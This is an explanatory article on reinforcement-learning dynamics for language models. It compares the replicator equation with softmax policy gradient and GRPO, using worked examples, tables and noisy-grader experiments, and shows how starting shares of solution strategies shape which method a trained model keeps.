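# How Reinforcement Learning Changes the Frequency of Competing Strategies

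## What does it mean for a strategy to gain share during training?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and reward. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and the training algorithm makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers use it to train programs that play games and large language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such systems can usually do a task in more than one way, and training changes how often they use each. Evolutionary biologists describe a similar change in animal populations with a short formula, the replicator equation. How far that formula applies to reinforcement learning is partly a question of proof and partly one of measurement, and both require care about what is being counted.

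Suppose a language model is asked how many pairs of positive integers x and y satisfy x² − y² = 45. It can search every possible value of x, from 1 to 23, and find three pairs. It can also use algebra, factoring the left side into (x − y)(x + y) and noting that 45 splits into two factors in three ways (1 × 45, 3 × 15, 5 × 9), each of which gives one pair. Or it can cut the search short, checking only squares up to 100, and wrongly answer "two" because it finds 49 − 4 and 81 − 36 but misses 529 − 484. Before training, the model might use algebra in 200 of 1,000 answers, search fully in 100 and cut the search short in 700. The question is how training changes these counts.

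Each of those 1,000 attempts is a *rollout*, one sampled attempt at a task from prompt to final answer. The model's *policy* is the probability distribution from which it draws responses. A *strategy* is a class of rollouts that use the same method. Its *share* is the probability that the model uses it on a given task, which is the sum of the policy's probabilities for every rollout in the class. Algebra starts with a share of 0.2. The *reward* is the score, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *advantage* of a rollout or a strategy is the reward it earns minus the model's current average reward. That average is 0.3 here, so algebra and full search each have an advantage of 0.7 and the short search has an advantage of −0.3.

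Algebra and full search earn the same reward because the reward doesn't depend on the method. Many real training runs work this way. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) rewarded its first reasoning model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format, but placed no constraints on the content of the reasoning.

### One round of training

The training algorithm samples rollouts from the current policy, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It then samples again from the updated policy. Training directly reinforces or discourages a strategy only when a sampled rollout uses it. If full search has a share of 0.1, it appears on average once in a set of ten rollouts, and about 35% of such sets don't include it at all.

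The parameters do not hold probabilities directly. For each option the model computes an unrestricted score, called a *logit*, and the *softmax* function converts the logits into probabilities:

πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the logit of option i and πᵢ is its probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. An option whose logit is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than another's has twice the probability. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero.

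In a real language model the options are tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time, and the probability of a rollout is the product of its token probabilities. The network has no logit for a strategy such as "algebra". *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes, for analysis, that each strategy does have a logit. In its theory, the model first draws a strategy from a softmax and then draws an answer given that strategy. This is a fairly drastic simplification, but it makes the share an explicit quantity that one can differentiate.

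Much of the evidence on language models comes from one algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

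In a group of ten answers that matches the shares above, two use algebra, one uses full search, and seven use short search. The mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each correct answer scores 1.53, each wrong one scores −0.65, and the ten scores add up to zero. If only one of the ten were correct, it would score 3.0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets this division as an adaptive step size, while Dr. GRPO, a variant listed in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), omits it. When all ten answers are correct, or all ten are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group's rewards don't push the model in either direction.

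Each training step in *DeepSeek-R1* used 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 questions. GRPO also *clips* its updates, so raising the probability of a rewarded rollout stops increasing the objective once that probability has risen by more than a set ratio since sampling.

The GRPO objective often includes a second term, the *KL penalty*, which lowers the objective as the model moves away from a reference policy, usually the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-ratio between the current policy's probabilities and the reference policy's, taken over responses from the current policy. Suppose the shares in the example move from 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 to 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The divergence over strategies alone is 1.2, and the divergence over full texts is at least as large. With the coefficient of 0.001 from *DeepSeek-R1*, a divergence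 of 1.2 subtracts 0.0012 units of reward, against a gain of 0.7. A penalty of this size would hardly slow the change. DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps.

*Pass@N*, also called coverage, is the fraction of problems that a model solves at least once in N sampled attempts. Researchers use it to measure which problems a model can solve at all, rather than how often it solves them. For one problem with success probability R, it equals 1 − (1 − R)ᴺ, and a benchmark score is the average over problems. At large N, this measure is very sensitive to rare strategies. If only one strategy solves a problem, and the model uses it in one rollout out of 1,000, then Pass@1 is 0.1% and Pass@1024 is 64%. If training cuts that share to one in 100,000, Pass@1 falls by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to notice, but Pass@1024 falls to 1%.

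### The replicator equation

The textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics* credits the first formal statement of the equation to Taylor and Jonker in 1978, who built on John Maynard Smith's work on animal conflict. For a population with several types it reads:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄), with f̄ = Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ

The share of type i is xᵢ, its payoff is fᵢ (for animals, reproductive success), and f̄ is the population's average payoff. The bracket is an advantage as defined above. A type's share grows when its payoff is above average, and the growth is proportional to its current share.

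Algebra, full search and the short search have shares of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 and payoffs of 1, 1 and 0, so the average payoff is 0.3. Algebra grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, full search grows at 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the short search shrinks at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The three rates add up to zero because the shares must always add up to one. As the correct strategies spread, the average payoff rises towards 1 and their advantage over it shrinks, so their growth tapers off.

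| Time | Algebra | Full search | Short search | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.359 | 0.179 | 0.462 | 0.538 |
| 2 | 0.507 | 0.253 | 0.240 | 0.760 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.328 | 0.015 | 0.985 |
| limit | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 1 |

Algebra has exactly twice the share of full search in every row. To see why, divide the equation by xᵢ, which gives the growth rate of the logarithm of the share, fᵢ − f̄. Subtract one strategy's growth rate from another's and the average drops out:

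d/dt ln(x₁/x₂) = f₁ − f₂

With equal payoffs, the right side is zero and the ratio never changes. The payoffs of algebra and the short search differ by 1, so the ratio of short search to algebra shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit of time. It starts at 3.5 and approaches zero without reaching it. Algebra may be quicker and more elegant than trying 23 values, but the reward doesn't account for either, so under this equation the initial ratio of the two correct methods determines their relative shares in the final policy.

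The calculation depends on three conditions. The first is that the list of strategies is fixed at the start and each strategy on it has a definite boundary.

Second, no new strategy can appear. A type with share zero has growth rate zero, however good its payoff would be. Biologists who want new types to arise add mutation. In the replicator-mutator equation, which *Replicator Dynamics* also covers, a fixed fraction of each type's offspring belongs to another type, so an absent type can appear. A softmax policy gives no strategy a share of exactly zero, so a strategy that seems new may only have been too rare to see. In a coding benchmark example from Cheng and colleagues, all 16 answers from the starting model compared pairs of positions directly, whereas 11 of 16 answers after training used binary search. The starting model may well have had binary search too, because a strategy with a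 share of 2% is missing from 16 samples about 72% of the time. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a central obstacle in the field is that it is usually unclear whether a behaviour was absent from a pretrained model or merely improbable, and Pass@N does not help because it counts solved problems, not the methods used to solve them.

The third condition is that each strategy has a well-defined payoff. In the population equation, fᵢ may depend on the shares, as it does when learners play against each other, but at any moment it must be a single number for each strategy. For a model that answers questions, the natural candidate is the strategy's *skill*, the expected reward when the model uses it. The table above adds the restriction that skill stays constant, which doesn't hold if fᵢ changes because the model makes fewer algebra mistakes as training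 goes on.

### One learner or a population

For biologists, a share is a proportion of a population. *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations* (Perepelitsa, 2019) describes the usual account, in which each animal always uses one inherited behaviour and there are no mutations. Animals that share a behaviour reproduce at a rate that depends on how their average success compares with that of the whole population. No individual learns anything, and the mix of behaviours changes because some animals leave more offspring.

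A language model in training is a single learner, so a strategy's share is the probability that the model uses it. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a dictionary between game theory and reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán (2026) calls population share and policy probability "the same number in both readings" and writes the replicator equation with one agent's action probabilities in place of the population shares xᵢ. The curve is smooth in the biological case because a large population changes gradually, but a learner's curve is smooth because a very small step size lets many small random updates average out.

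When there are many learners, a strategy's share of the population can differ from the probability that any one learner uses it. Algebra has a share of 0.3 in a population of a hundred agents that each use it with probability 0.3, and also in one where thirty agents always use it and seventy never do. Perepelitsa found such a difference in a large population whose members choose actions in proportion to the rewards they have accumulated. In games with a mixed equilibrium, the population's average settled at the equilibrium value, while individual members generally kept different probabilities.

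Averages over tasks can mislead in the same way. A model that uses algebra in half of its answers might choose between algebra and search at random on every problem, or it might use algebra on every equation and search on every puzzle. *Select and Improve* (2026) found something like the second pattern in controlled experiments, where reinforcement learning taught models to use different strategies for different types of problem. A single share for a whole benchmark would hide this pattern, so it makes sense to define shares task by task.

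### Sorting rollouts into strategies

The starting counts of 200, 100 and 700 treat the full search and the short search as different strategies, but one could just as well call them one method, carried out well or badly. With two labels, search starts with a share of 0.8 and a payoff of 0.125 and ends with a share of 0.33 and a payoff of 1, because the short searches die out. An observer using those labels would conclude that the model had learned to search better, even though under three labels no strategy improved and only the shares changed. So the "well-defined payoff" that the equation requires depends partly on how one draws the boundaries between strategies.

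The most obvious approach is to sort responses by methods that a person would recognise. Cheng and colleagues sort by what they call a reasoning route, which they identify by how a response represents the problem and by its key mechanism, ignoring notation, arithmetic and the final answer. Analytic reduction and exhaustive search count as two routes. (The short and full searches above would probably count as one.) A language model extracts a description of the strategy from each reasoning trace, and the researchers group the descriptions for each question. People can read and dispute these labels and use them to compare models, but the labels are only as reliable as the labeller. *OPMD* (2026), which compares solution routes across models in a similar way, hid the models' identities from its annotators, but acknowledges that agreement between two model annotations measures consistency, not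 accuracy against a human standard. A matching route also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is correct.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, a paper mainly about policies that collapse onto a single strategy, ignore what the text of a rollout means and sort by how rollouts respond to training. For each rollout i they take the gradient Uᵢ of its log-probability, that is, the direction in parameter space that raises this log-probability fastest. A small update on rollout j with learning rate η and advantage Aⱼ moves the parameters by η Aⱼ Uⱼ. To first order, the log-probability of rollout i then changes by:

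η Aⱼ Kᵢⱼ, with Kᵢⱼ = Uᵢ · Uⱼ

If the coupling Kᵢⱼ is positive, rewarding j also makes i more likely. If it is negative, rewarding j makes i less likely. If it is near zero, the two hardly affect each other.

Two rollouts can have a positive coupling without belonging to the same strategy. In the toy example, with one logit per strategy, the coupling between algebra and full search is +0.24 because rewarding either one takes probability away from the short search, and some of that probability goes to the other. The definition therefore also requires that the two rollouts have nearly the same coupling with every other rollout under examination, to within a fraction ε of the largest coupling in the set. Algebra and full search fail that test by a wide margin, since their couplings differ by as much as 1.1 and the largest coupling is 1.34. This kind of similarity is not transitive, since i can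 resemble j, and j resemble k, without i resembling k. To get clean classes, Huang and colleagues list each rollout's neighbours and count two rollouts as the same strategy only when their lists are identical.

They then checked the result against methods that people would recognise. They took Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's correct solutions to the MATH-500 problems and had another language model label the method used in each. Pairs of solutions that used the same method were substantially more positively coupled than pairs that used different ones, and with ε at 0.05 the classes matched the methods. This is encouraging, but it covers only one small model and one set of mathematics problems. The check also left out wrong answers, so it doesn't show which class something like the short search would belong to.

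The update-based definition fits the replicator equation better, because rollouts that respond alike to every update become more or less likely together and can share a single payoff. But it is much harder to use, because the classes depend on the choice of ε, the sampled rollouts and the current parameters, and so can shift during training. For their proofs, Huang and colleagues freeze the classes at the start of training. They call it impractical to track the classes' shares directly, and in their training experiments they use recognisable solution methods as a stand-in.

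## Does reinforcement learning follow the replicator equation?

Some learning rules follow the replicator equation arbitrarily closely if the learning rate is low enough. The algorithms used to train language models follow a related equation that multiplies by a strategy's own share twice instead of once, so rare strategies grow much more slowly than under the replicator equation. Both results assume an idealised learner with a fixed list of strategies, one payoff for each, and no other tasks to learn.

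### Cross's learning rule

In 1973 the economist John Cross proposed a rule for a learner that keeps no record except its current probabilities. In each round it draws an action, receives a reward r between 0 and 1, and shifts probability towards that action in proportion to the reward. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, write out the update, where pᵢ is the probability of action i and α is the step size:

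- if the learner chose action i, pᵢ rises by α r (1 − pᵢ)
- for every other action j, pⱼ falls by α r pⱼ

In the earlier example of the equation x² − y² = 45, suppose the shares are 0.2 for algebra, 0.1 for full search and 0.7 for the short search, and the step size is 0.1. If the learner draws algebra, which earns a reward of 1, algebra rises from 0.2 to 0.28 and the other two each lose a tenth of their share. If it draws full search, which also earns 1, algebra falls from 0.2 to 0.18. If it draws the short search, which earns 0, nothing changes. The average change in algebra's share is therefore 0.2 × 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.014.

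The general calculation is the same. Strategy i gains when the learner draws it, which happens with probability pᵢ, and loses when the learner draws something else that pays. If fᵢ is the expected reward of strategy i, then:

E[Δpᵢ] = pᵢ · α fᵢ (1 − pᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼ · α fⱼ pᵢ = α pᵢ (fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ fⱼ)

This is α times the right-hand side of the replicator equation. In the example, the replicator rate for algebra was 0.14, and a tenth of that is 0.014.

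The average change matches the replicator equation exactly at any step size, but individual rounds vary. With α = 0.1, the probability of choosing algebra rises by 0.08, falls by 0.02 or stays the same. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that if one unit of time stands for 1/α rounds, the learner's path converges to the replicator path as α goes to zero. Over a fixed time t the learner goes through t/α rounds, and the random part of each change has a size of about α. These independent errors partly cancel, so their sum is of the order of √(αt). Dividing the step size by 100 therefore reduces the typical deviation from the replicator path by a factor of 10.

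### What the limit requires

The approximation requires fixing a time span first and then choosing a step size small enough for that span. Ianni's *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Through Reinforcement* describes the results in this line of work as approximating the learning process over any finite time interval. They don't guarantee that a learner with a given step size stays near the replicator curve forever, and in general it won't. Each time Cross's learner draws the same rewarded action, the gap between that action's probability and 1 is multiplied by 1 − αr. The learner can therefore keep drawing that action forever with positive probability, even if it pays less than an alternative. The replicator curve never ends on the inferior action if the better one starts with positive probability.

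The rewards must also lie between 0 and 1. If r were negative, the formula would lower the chosen action's probability by α|r|(1 − pᵢ), which would make the probability of a rare enough action negative. A learner that responds to bad outcomes therefore needs a different rule for them, which can lead to a different equation. In a working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin give conditions for the replicator limit and find that when those conditions fail, a second effect called *probability matching* appears alongside the replicator dynamics.

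Probability matching, which means choosing actions about as often as they succeed, can arise from a simple learning rule. Suppose that exactly one of two actions would succeed in each round, and that it is the first action in 70% of rounds. After a success, the learner shifts its choice probabilities a fraction α of the way towards always choosing the same action. After a failure, it shifts them the same fraction towards always choosing the other. Every update therefore favours the action that would have succeeded, so the probability p of choosing the first action changes by α(0.7 − p) on average and settles around 0.7. Under the replicator equation, the learner would instead end up choosing the first action every time.

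### Other rules with the same limit

*Multiplicative weights* is an algorithm that multiplies each strategy's probability by exp(η fᵢ) in each round and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. In terms of logits, every strategy's score rises by its payoff times the learning rate η. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, derive the replicator equation from the continuous version in two lines. If the logits change at rates dθᵢ/dt, then any softmax policy obeys:

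dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (dθᵢ/dt − Σⱼ pⱼ dθⱼ/dt)

Setting dθᵢ/dt = fᵢ gives the replicator equation. If the payoffs fᵢ are constant, the step size η doesn't need to be small, because after n rounds each probability is proportional to its starting value times exp(ηn fᵢ), which is exactly the replicator solution at time ηn.

However, the learner must know what every strategy would have earned. A learner that observes only the reward for its own choice can estimate the rest by dividing each observed reward by the probability of the choice. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm explain that this division makes up for how seldom the learner updates a rare strategy's score. A strategy with a share of 1% gets one update in a hundred rounds, and the division makes that update a hundred times as large. The updates are correct on average but vary widely, which is another reason for a small step size.

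In a rule from Erev and Roth, the learner adds each reward to a running total for the action that earned it and chooses actions in proportion to their totals. This rule follows the replicator equation with the rate of change divided by the sum of the totals, so the learner takes the same path but moves more and more slowly as rewards accumulate. Perepelitsa's population used a rule of this type.

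The *natural policy gradient* also leads to the replicator equation. An ordinary gradient step follows the direction that increases reward most for a given change in the logits, but the same change in the logits can alter the policy a lot or hardly at all, depending on how likely the options are. The natural gradient instead follows the direction that increases reward most for a given change in the probability distribution, measured approximately by the KL divergence from the current policy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model training with unreliable graders, sets this out for a softmax over strategies. Maximising the expected advantage minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the current policy yields multiplicative weights, which become the replicator equation for small η. GRPO's KL penalty is a different term, since it measures divergence from a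 fixed reference policy.

These rules share a limit but can behave differently at finite step sizes. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare multiplicative weights with two models of imitation and biological selection, and find that at these step sizes the three may diverge drastically even in very simple two-by-two games. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, keeps an extra mutation-like term even in the limit.

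### Why ordinary policy gradient differs

Language-model training uses gradient methods that leave out both the division by pᵢ and the natural gradient's correction. With one logit per strategy, the slope of the expected reward with respect to logit i is pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), or pᵢAᵢ, where Aᵢ is the advantage. *Softmax policy gradient* moves each logit at that rate. Substituting it into the softmax formula above gives:

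dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ [pᵢ Aᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ² Aⱼ]

The right side of the replicator equation is pᵢAᵢ. Here the strategy's share pᵢ appears twice, once outside the bracket and once inside. In the running example, algebra's share therefore starts to grow at a rate of 0.050 instead of 0.14, and full search's at 0.018 instead of 0.07. Algebra starts with twice the share of full search but grows nearly three times as fast, so the ratio of their shares rises. Under the replicator equation it would stay constant, because the two methods are equally rewarded.

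The replicator equation and softmax policy gradient can move a strategy's share in opposite directions, not just at different speeds. Suppose the best strategy always succeeds and has a share of 5%, a second strategy succeeds 90% of the time and has a share of 70%, and a third always fails and has the remaining 25%. The average reward is 0.68. Under the replicator equation, the best strategy's share grows at a rate of 0.05 × (1 − 0.68) = 0.016. Under softmax policy gradient, it shrinks at first, at a rate of 0.0025. The best strategy's logit rises, but its share falls because the learner draws the second strategy much more often, which makes that strategy's logit rise nearly ten times as fast.

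With only two strategies the comparison is cleaner. Let the better one always earn 1 and the other always 0, let p be the share of the better one, and let a single logit control p. With a learning rate of 1, the three rates are:

- replicator equation: dp/dt = p(1 − p)
- softmax policy gradient: dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²
- GRPO with a perfect grader: dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

Integrating these from a small starting share up to 50% gives the following times.

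| Starting share | Replicator | GRPO | Softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 5.3 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 20 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 63 | 1,013 |

Under the replicator equation, a strategy takes ln 99, or about 4.6, units of time to rise from 1% to 50%. GRPO takes over four times as long, and softmax policy gradient takes more than twenty times as long. All three curves are symmetric, so for each, rising from 50% to 99% takes just as long as rising from 1% to 50%.

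The gap comes from how much a single success changes a strategy's share. Suppose the learner draws a strategy with a share of 1% and it succeeds. Under Cross's rule with a step size of 0.1, its share jumps to about 11%. The jump would be about the same size from a share of 0.1%, so rarity slows the strategy only by making the draw less likely, which gives the single factor of p. Under softmax policy gradient with a learning rate of 0.1, the strategy's logit rises by about 0.1, which raises its share only to about 1.1%. Rarity then reduces both the chance of the draw and its effect, which gives p². The factor (1 − p)² arises in the same way when failures become rare.

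GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which here is √(p(1 − p)). At a share of 1%, this raises a successful attempt's advantage from 0.99 to about 10. The division lowers the exponent by 1/2, to 3/2, midway between the other two.

The units of time depend on the learning rate, so 108 and 4.6 can't be used to compare how much computation the methods need. Using two separate softmax logits instead of one would by itself halve the times for softmax policy gradient and GRPO. But the learning rate doesn't affect the proportion by which the times grow as the starting share falls. Lowering the share from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the time by 1.5 for the replicator equation, 3.2 for GRPO and 9.4 for softmax policy gradient.

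### GRPO with an imperfect grader

The 3/2 exponent is a special case of a result from Rad and colleagues, who study what happens when the grader makes mistakes, such as when unit tests miss a bug or reject a valid program. They group a model's answers to one prompt into "reasoning modes", their term for strategies, give each mode its own logit, and assume that every mode is either correct or incorrect.

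The grader has a *true-positive rate* (TPR), the fraction of correct answers it accepts, and a *false-positive rate* (FPR), the fraction of wrong answers it accepts. Statisticians call the difference, J = TPR − FPR, Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate.

Let p now be the share of correct answers. The grader accepts a fraction q = FPR + Jp of all answers, and the rewards have a standard deviation of σ = √(q(1 − q)). A correct answer earns TPR on average, so its average normalised advantage is (TPR − q)/σ, which simplifies to J(1 − p)/σ. For a wrong answer it is −Jp/σ. The gap between them is J/σ. With a single logit for correct against incorrect, this gives:

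dp/dt = η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]²

With a perfect grader, J is 1 and σ is √(p(1 − p)), which gives the 3/2 power. If J is positive, accuracy rises towards 100%. If J is zero, accuracy does not change systematically. If J is negative, accuracy falls towards zero, and longer training does not reverse the decline.

A grader can be quite bad and still have a positive J. Suppose a model answers 12.8% of problems correctly, and the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. About 60% of the rewarded answers are then wrong, because the model gives far more wrong answers than correct ones. Training still raises accuracy, because each correct answer is more likely to be rewarded than each wrong one.

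Noise in this model affects how fast the learner improves but not where it ends up. It also changes how the remaining errors shrink late in training. Under the replicator equation they shrink exponentially. Under GRPO they shrink in proportion to 1/t² if the grader never rejects a correct answer, and only to 1/t if it sometimes does. When nearly all answers are correct and the grader accepts all of them, the rewards hardly vary, and dividing by their small spread magnifies the remaining signal. False rejections keep the spread from vanishing, so the signal is magnified less. A KL penalty towards the starting model would change the endpoint. Accuracy would stop at an intermediate level, above the starting accuracy if J is positive and below it if J is negative.

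### The coding test

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight language model, with GRPO on 10,239 problems, using groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. Unit tests determined whether each answer was correct, and the researchers then corrupted the reward at random to produce a grader with a chosen TPR and FPR. They ran each setting five times, with each run lasting 1,410 gradient steps, or two passes through the data. They evaluated the model on 594 separate problems using the uncorrupted tests, and its accuracy started at about 12.8%.

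The last column of the table below comes from solving the equation above, not from the paper. The solution crudely assumes that the model starts at 12.8% on every problem, and the time scale is set so that the perfect grader gives the observed 20.8%.

| J | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after training | Accuracy from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% | 20.8% (fitted) |
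| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% | 14.3% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% | 12.4% |

The direction of change matched the prediction in every row. Accuracy rose when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was slightly negative.

The reversal at J = 0 is weaker evidence for this particular equation than it may appear, because any algorithm that reliably increases the expected reward will reverse there, whether its exponent is 1, 3/2 or 2. The expected reward is FPR + Jp, so when J is negative, a learner gets more reward by being wrong more often. The coding test confirms that the model learns whatever raises its reward, even when that reward is corrupted, but it can't distinguish the GRPO equation from the replicator equation.

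The sizes of the changes are more informative, and they only partly agree with the equation. The results for the two graders with J = 0.3 are close to the calculated values, including the advantage of the grader that makes only false rejections. At low accuracy that grader gives few rewards, so σ is small, and dividing by it amplifies the effect of the few correct answers the grader accepts. The January version of the paper cites this result to support its late-stage rates of 1/t and 1/t², but those rates favour the grader with no false rejections, which did worse. The rates apply when accuracy is near 100%, and accuracy in these runs never exceeded 21%.

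The collapse at J = −0.1 doesn't fit at all. A grader that is only slightly misleading should have caused a loss of less than half a percentage point in that time, but the actual loss was 12.6 points. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may contribute to the collapse by writing longer answers that run into the length limit, because the software gives cut-off answers a reward of zero. This adds false rejections and makes the real J lower than intended. A change that spreads to all problems at once through the shared network could also produce a collapse like this, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

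A direct test of the curve would track the probability of success on individual training problems and compare its path with the competing exponents. The published results average over validation problems of varied difficulty, which blurs the individual curves together. They also record only whether answers were correct, so they don't show the shares of different correct methods.

The conference version of the paper adds a second experiment, which uses proximal policy optimization instead of GRPO. Rad and colleagues trained DeepSeek-LLM-7B-chat on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, from a starting accuracy of about 24%. Runs with J at 1.0 and 0.3 ended at about 63–64%, the run with J at zero stayed near 21–22%, and the run at −0.1 fell to 1–3%. This is better evidence for "rate, not fate" than the coding test, because a heavily corrupted reward led to the same final accuracy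 as a clean one. It also shows that the reversal doesn't depend on GRPO's normalisation, as expected if the reversal follows from the expected reward alone.

### Where the idealisation gives way

As in the replicator equation, a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero under the softmax and GRPO equations. Rad and colleagues conclude that if a language model starts with no chance of solving a prompt, training on that prompt can't begin. A starting chance of one in a billion is hardly better in practice.

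Whether a strategy with zero probability can reappear depends on the particular learning equations. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe rules that convert scores into probabilities by geometric projection instead of a softmax. Under these rules, a strategy's probability can drop to zero in finite time and later rise again, because its score keeps changing in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues build a learner on an evolutionary equation in which an absent strategy grows if its payoff is above average. Both approaches need an estimate of what the absent strategy would earn. Zhang and colleagues' learner takes its estimates from a store of recent attempts and assigns a reward of zero to any action not in the store, so it still can't discover an untried action when rewards are non-negative.

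Clipping makes little difference when the steps are small. Rad and colleagues show that when the learning rate η is far below the clipping threshold, clipping changes the equation only by terms of order η². With larger steps, clipping can limit how fast a strategy spreads. If it limited a strategy's growth to 20% per batch, the strategy would need at least 22 batches to go from 1% to 50%, however large its advantage.

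Small groups have a larger effect, and they slow rare strategies most. The 3/2 exponent requires groups large enough for their standard deviation to match the true one. With a share of 1% and groups of eight, 92% of groups contain no success and contribute nothing. When a group contains a single success, its normalised advantage is √7, or about 2.6, compared with 10 in the equation. Averaged over groups, the push on the logit is only about a quarter of the ideal value, and the share takes roughly 44 units of time to rise from 1% to 50%, instead of 20. For strategies much rarer than one in eight, GRPO with groups of eight behaves like ordinary softmax policy gradient with a learning rate 2.6 times as high.

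Sampling a finite group of answers per prompt also adds randomness around the average path. Rad and colleagues compare this to *genetic drift*, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. The fluctuations are proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the number of answers per prompt halves them.

The most drastic simplification is to give each strategy its own logit. Rad and colleagues list as a limitation that their analysis ignores parameters shared across prompts and strategies. Huang and colleagues' coupling Kᵢⱼ measures how much an update on rollout j changes the log-probability of rollout i. If each strategy is treated as a single rollout, the average growth rate of ln pᵢ under policy gradient is Σⱼ pⱼ Aⱼ Kᵢⱼ. For this to match the replicator equation, each strategy would need a coupling of 1/pᵢ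 with itself and zero with the others. A strategy with a 1% share would therefore need a self-coupling of 100, but with one softmax logit per strategy, self-coupling can never exceed 2.

In a real network, the couplings depend on how the model represents each method. The full search and the short search begin with the same steps, so rewarding a full search may also make the opening of a short search more likely. The short search could then gain probability from the full search's success, and no equation based only on shares and rewards would account for that gain.

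## How much do starting shares and chance decide which strategy prevails?

The starting shares mostly determine how long the best strategy takes to win when rewards differ, but they can decide the winner when rewards are equal. Under the replicator equation, two equally rewarded strategies keep their starting ratio. Softmax policy gradient and GRPO instead favour the more common strategy, and if the two start with equal shares, chance in the first few samples can decide which one prevails.

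### Equal rewards, unequal starts

Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, published a short proof in July 2026. Take two strategies that share the highest reward, and let A be their common advantage. The logarithm of the ratio of their shares is the difference between their logits, which softmax policy gradient raises at the rates p₁A and p₂A, so:

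d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = p₁A − p₂A = (p₁ − p₂)A

A is positive as long as some worse strategy keeps a share, which is always the case under a softmax. If strategy 1 starts with the larger share, the right side is positive and the ratio rises. The sign could change only if the two shares became equal, which can't happen because the ratio starts above 1 and rises from there. So the ratio increases forever.

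In the running example, if R is the ratio of algebra to full search and b is the share of the short search, which always fails, the equations have an exact solution:

(R − 1)³(R + 1)/R² = 1.75 (1 − b)/b

GRPO follows the same path at a different speed, because it divides every advantage for a prompt by the same number. The values in the table are for a learning rate of 1 and groups large enough that sampling error can be ignored.

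| Short search | Algebra | Full search | Ratio | Time, policy gradient | Time, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 36% | 14% | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 75% | 15% | 5.0 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 92% | 6.5% | 14 | 62 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2.3% | 43 | 530 | 35 |

Full search gives the right answer every time, but its share peaks at about 17% and then falls. Under the replicator equation, it would rise to 33% and stay there.

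The ratio grows without limit, but slowly. Once failures are rare, it is proportional to 1/√b, where b is the failure share, so b has to fall tenfold for the ratio to roughly triple. Small groups slow this growth further because a group with no failures produces no update. With 16 rollouts per prompt and a 1% failure rate, that happens in 85% of groups. If a run stops at 90% accuracy, full search has a larger share than it had at the start, and anyone who inspected the model would see no sign that either strategy was disappearing.

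Rad and colleagues prove a more general version for GRPO with any number of correct strategies. Let yᵢ be the share of strategy i among correct answers only. Then:

dyᵢ/dt = κ yᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ yⱼ²)

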